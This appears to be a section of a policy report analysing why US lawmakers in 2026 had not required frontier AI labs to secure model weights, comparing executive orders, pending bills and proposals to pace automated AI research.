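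Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also makes it federal policy to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. It tells agencies to strengthen their own networks and share information about software flaws with industry, but gives labs no security duties. Its provisions on protecting models apply while the government has a model to examine, when labs can expect the government to guard it against hackers and insiders.

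The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Congress could still pass a security mandate. Mondaq noted that even the voluntary review could become nearly compulsory in practice, because a lab that declined might face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The White House kept to voluntary measures in September, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating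 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### What Congress has proposed

Congress has hardly voted on AI at all, and it hasn't rejected a mandate for strict security. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three AI bills in the Senate with no timetable for a vote. A weight-security bill would have faced the same delay whatever anyone thought about its effect on research.

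*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as they stood in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
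- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, again after independent testing.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs and make models meet government safety standards before a lab uses them, even internally. Its sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, had published an outline in November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented as sweeping.

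The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no required level of weight security in any of the bills it covers. A regulator might add one later through SAFE AI's safety standards or MONITOR's conditions for approval. But most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to come into force. If a lab then needed another 1.5 to 2 years to reach SL4, as the Gladstone report's expert estimated, the protection would arrive at least three years after the bill passed.

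Successive versions of the FRONTIER Act show that the main dispute was over whether Washington or the states should make the rules. The bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that drew heavy criticism because it would have overridden state AI laws. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December the bill no longer contained that provision, and Obernolte, a Republican, was no longer formally a sponsor.

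Obernolte did appeal to the AI race, but in support of his own bill. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he says that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation" and that the bill would keep the United States the global leader. Concern about speed led him to confine the rules to the largest developers and most advanced models, but he still proposed audits and incident reports.

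Several proposals would expose security failures without requiring a particular level of security. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the July version of FRONTIER would have made labs report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities. It might have helped with the unfixed flaws that a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris. Neither measure would noticeably slow research.

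The labs lobby on these bills too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The criticism is about the power to stop dangerous releases, so it is evidence that a lab will resist some regulation. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would fight a security mandate, and the company's own policy favours eventual industry-wide security at about SL4.

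### Other reasons for the missing mandate

Doubt about the danger explains much of the delay before 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills, in April. The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos.

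Binding rules on weight security might have followed if doubt had been the only obstacle. They didn't, perhaps partly because Mythos made officials afraid that somebody with access to such a model could break into banks' systems. That fear led to questions about who should get the model and when, and to a federal effort to find and fix software flaws. A stolen copy would be just as dangerous to a bank, but the June order deals far more with testing and releasing models than with preventing their theft.

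General opposition to regulation is harder to separate from the speed argument, because fear of slowing AI is one of the main reasons people oppose regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes Washington's resistance to state AI laws to concern about the chilling effect of overregulation on AI development. Someone with that concern will probably oppose a security mandate without estimating how much it would slow research. Better engineering that reduces the slowdown might win over people who object to the delay, but it would do little to persuade those who object to federal rules as such.

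The lack of an agreed standard is also an obstacle. The law that Mitch and colleagues sketched in 2025 would have drawn on NIST standards "if developed". In 2026 the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the call for a sprint to SL5, was still asking the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. But the lack of a standard can result from weak political interest as well as cause it. The European drafters used RAND's imperfect scale to write SL3 into a draft, then took SL3 out.

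The government also lacks enough people to enforce a mandate. The obvious agency for the job is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and the Institute for Progress had earlier recommended 184 staff. The $84 million would be about a twelfth of what RAND assumes a state could spend on a top-priority operation to steal weights, and CAISI would have many other duties. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, observed that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with the releases. Inspecting buildings, networks and staff vetting at every lab would take still more people.

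These explanations are compatible. Doubt about the threat fits the years before April 2026 well but the months since poorly. Weak capacity and missing standards would explain a slow or modest mandate, but Congress didn't order officials to write a standard and hire inspectors, though it could have. Opposition to regulation fits the whole period, and worry about losing to China is a large part of that opposition. The record contains no example of a politician who considered a requirement to protect weights, estimated how much it would slow research, and rejected it for that reason.

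### Burdens that Washington accepted

The race with China has not stopped Washington from imposing burdens on AI companies, as chip export controls show. Since 2022 the government has barred American firms from selling their best AI chips to China, at great cost to Nvidia, the leading maker. Nvidia argued that the controls would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, but the government kept most of them. It has wavered, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. But a year later members of both parties were attacking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed.

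Export controls on chips show that the government will let a company lose money to protect the American lead. Supporters of strict security can say that they are asking for the same thing, since both policies keep something valuable out of China. But a security mandate would slow American labs, whereas export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and, if anything, leave those labs with more chips.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials were evidently willing to harm one of the country's leading labs during the AI race when they cared enough about something else, in this case control over how the military uses AI. The designation threatens a company's business with the government and its contractors, but it doesn't require anyone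 to work on an isolated network. It also applies to only one lab, so we can't infer from it how officials would react to a rule that slowed all of them.

Controls on release are the best counterexample, because they affect every leading lab. In June the White House denied that it intended to license models. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. They also reported that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In May the administration had put off a voluntary review for fear of losing the lead. Seven months later it had accepted considerably more intrusive oversight, even though China was still competing.

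These burdens fall on sales, contracts and releases, so a lab can bear them all without slowing its research. Washington has therefore never had to decide whether to accept slower research for the sake of security. SAFE AI would raise that question directly by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them, and require people to keep meaningful oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

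### When slowing down is the aim

SAFE AI's limits reflect a wider campaign. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI would soon take over AI research and that capabilities would then rise too fast for anyone to control. According to the Institute for Progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace.

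The AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes its plan, in which the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

For people who hold these views, slower research isn't a drawback in itself. If a government wanted labs to work at 70 percent of their present pace, and strict security already slowed them by 10 percent, the government would need to cut the remaining pace by only about 22 percent (0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7). In the break-even calculation, the months lost to security would count as time gained for safety work, as long as China slowed down too.

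That condition is essential, and most advocates of pacing don't want the United States to slow down alone. Fist and colleagues warn that regulation without an international agreement could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and they want to avoid policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. They share this concern with opponents of a mandate, although they are far more willing to see research slow down.

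Strict security is also an imprecise way to control the pace of research. The Institute for Progress suggests identifying the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and, once a lab crosses a threshold, encouraging it to move chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing models to use. By contrast, isolated networks and restricted access to the best model slow all work that needs that model, and probably slow safety research more than most. A legislator who mandated strict security to get less of the riskiest research and more safety work would get somewhat less of both.

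Pacing makes theft more damaging in one respect. If a lab delays building its next model, its current best one stays valuable for longer, and a thief outside a pacing agreement could use a stolen copy to continue the research everyone else had stopped. Such an agreement would therefore need strong protection for weights. The Institute for Progress lists its guidelines for weight security under extending the American lead, which it wants to use to manage the risks of automated research. Aschenbrenner similarly argues for using part of the lead on safety.

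The two camps differ more sharply over secrets. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to keep their methods secret, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2040 plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. A mandate like that would protect only the weights and drop the measures that keep researchers from talking to one another. It would probably slow research less than a mandate that also covered secrets, but it would give Chinese labs many of the American labs' methods, so it makes sense only if the agreement holds.

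The Institute for Progress takes several objections to pacing seriously. Slower progress could delay medicines and economic growth. Nobody knows how much automated research would speed up progress, and Epoch AI's tests had found no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. "Pacing" could mean almost anything, from a speed limit on a few experiments to a general pause. A regulator might misuse its authority to set the pace, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Each country would also have a strong reason to cheat on an agreement. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying one, and that none of this technology is mature. Kokotajlo himself conceded that his audience would probably not listen.

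Supporters of strict security also face a political risk. When everyone saw lost speed as a regrettable side effect, supporters could promise to minimise it. Now some of their allies would welcome a slowdown, and opponents can suspect that a security mandate is a pause under another name. Supporters could answer that suspicion by having the law require that security measures be chosen and reviewed to minimise the slowdown. Advocates of pacing could then argue for their limits separately, as SAFE AI does.
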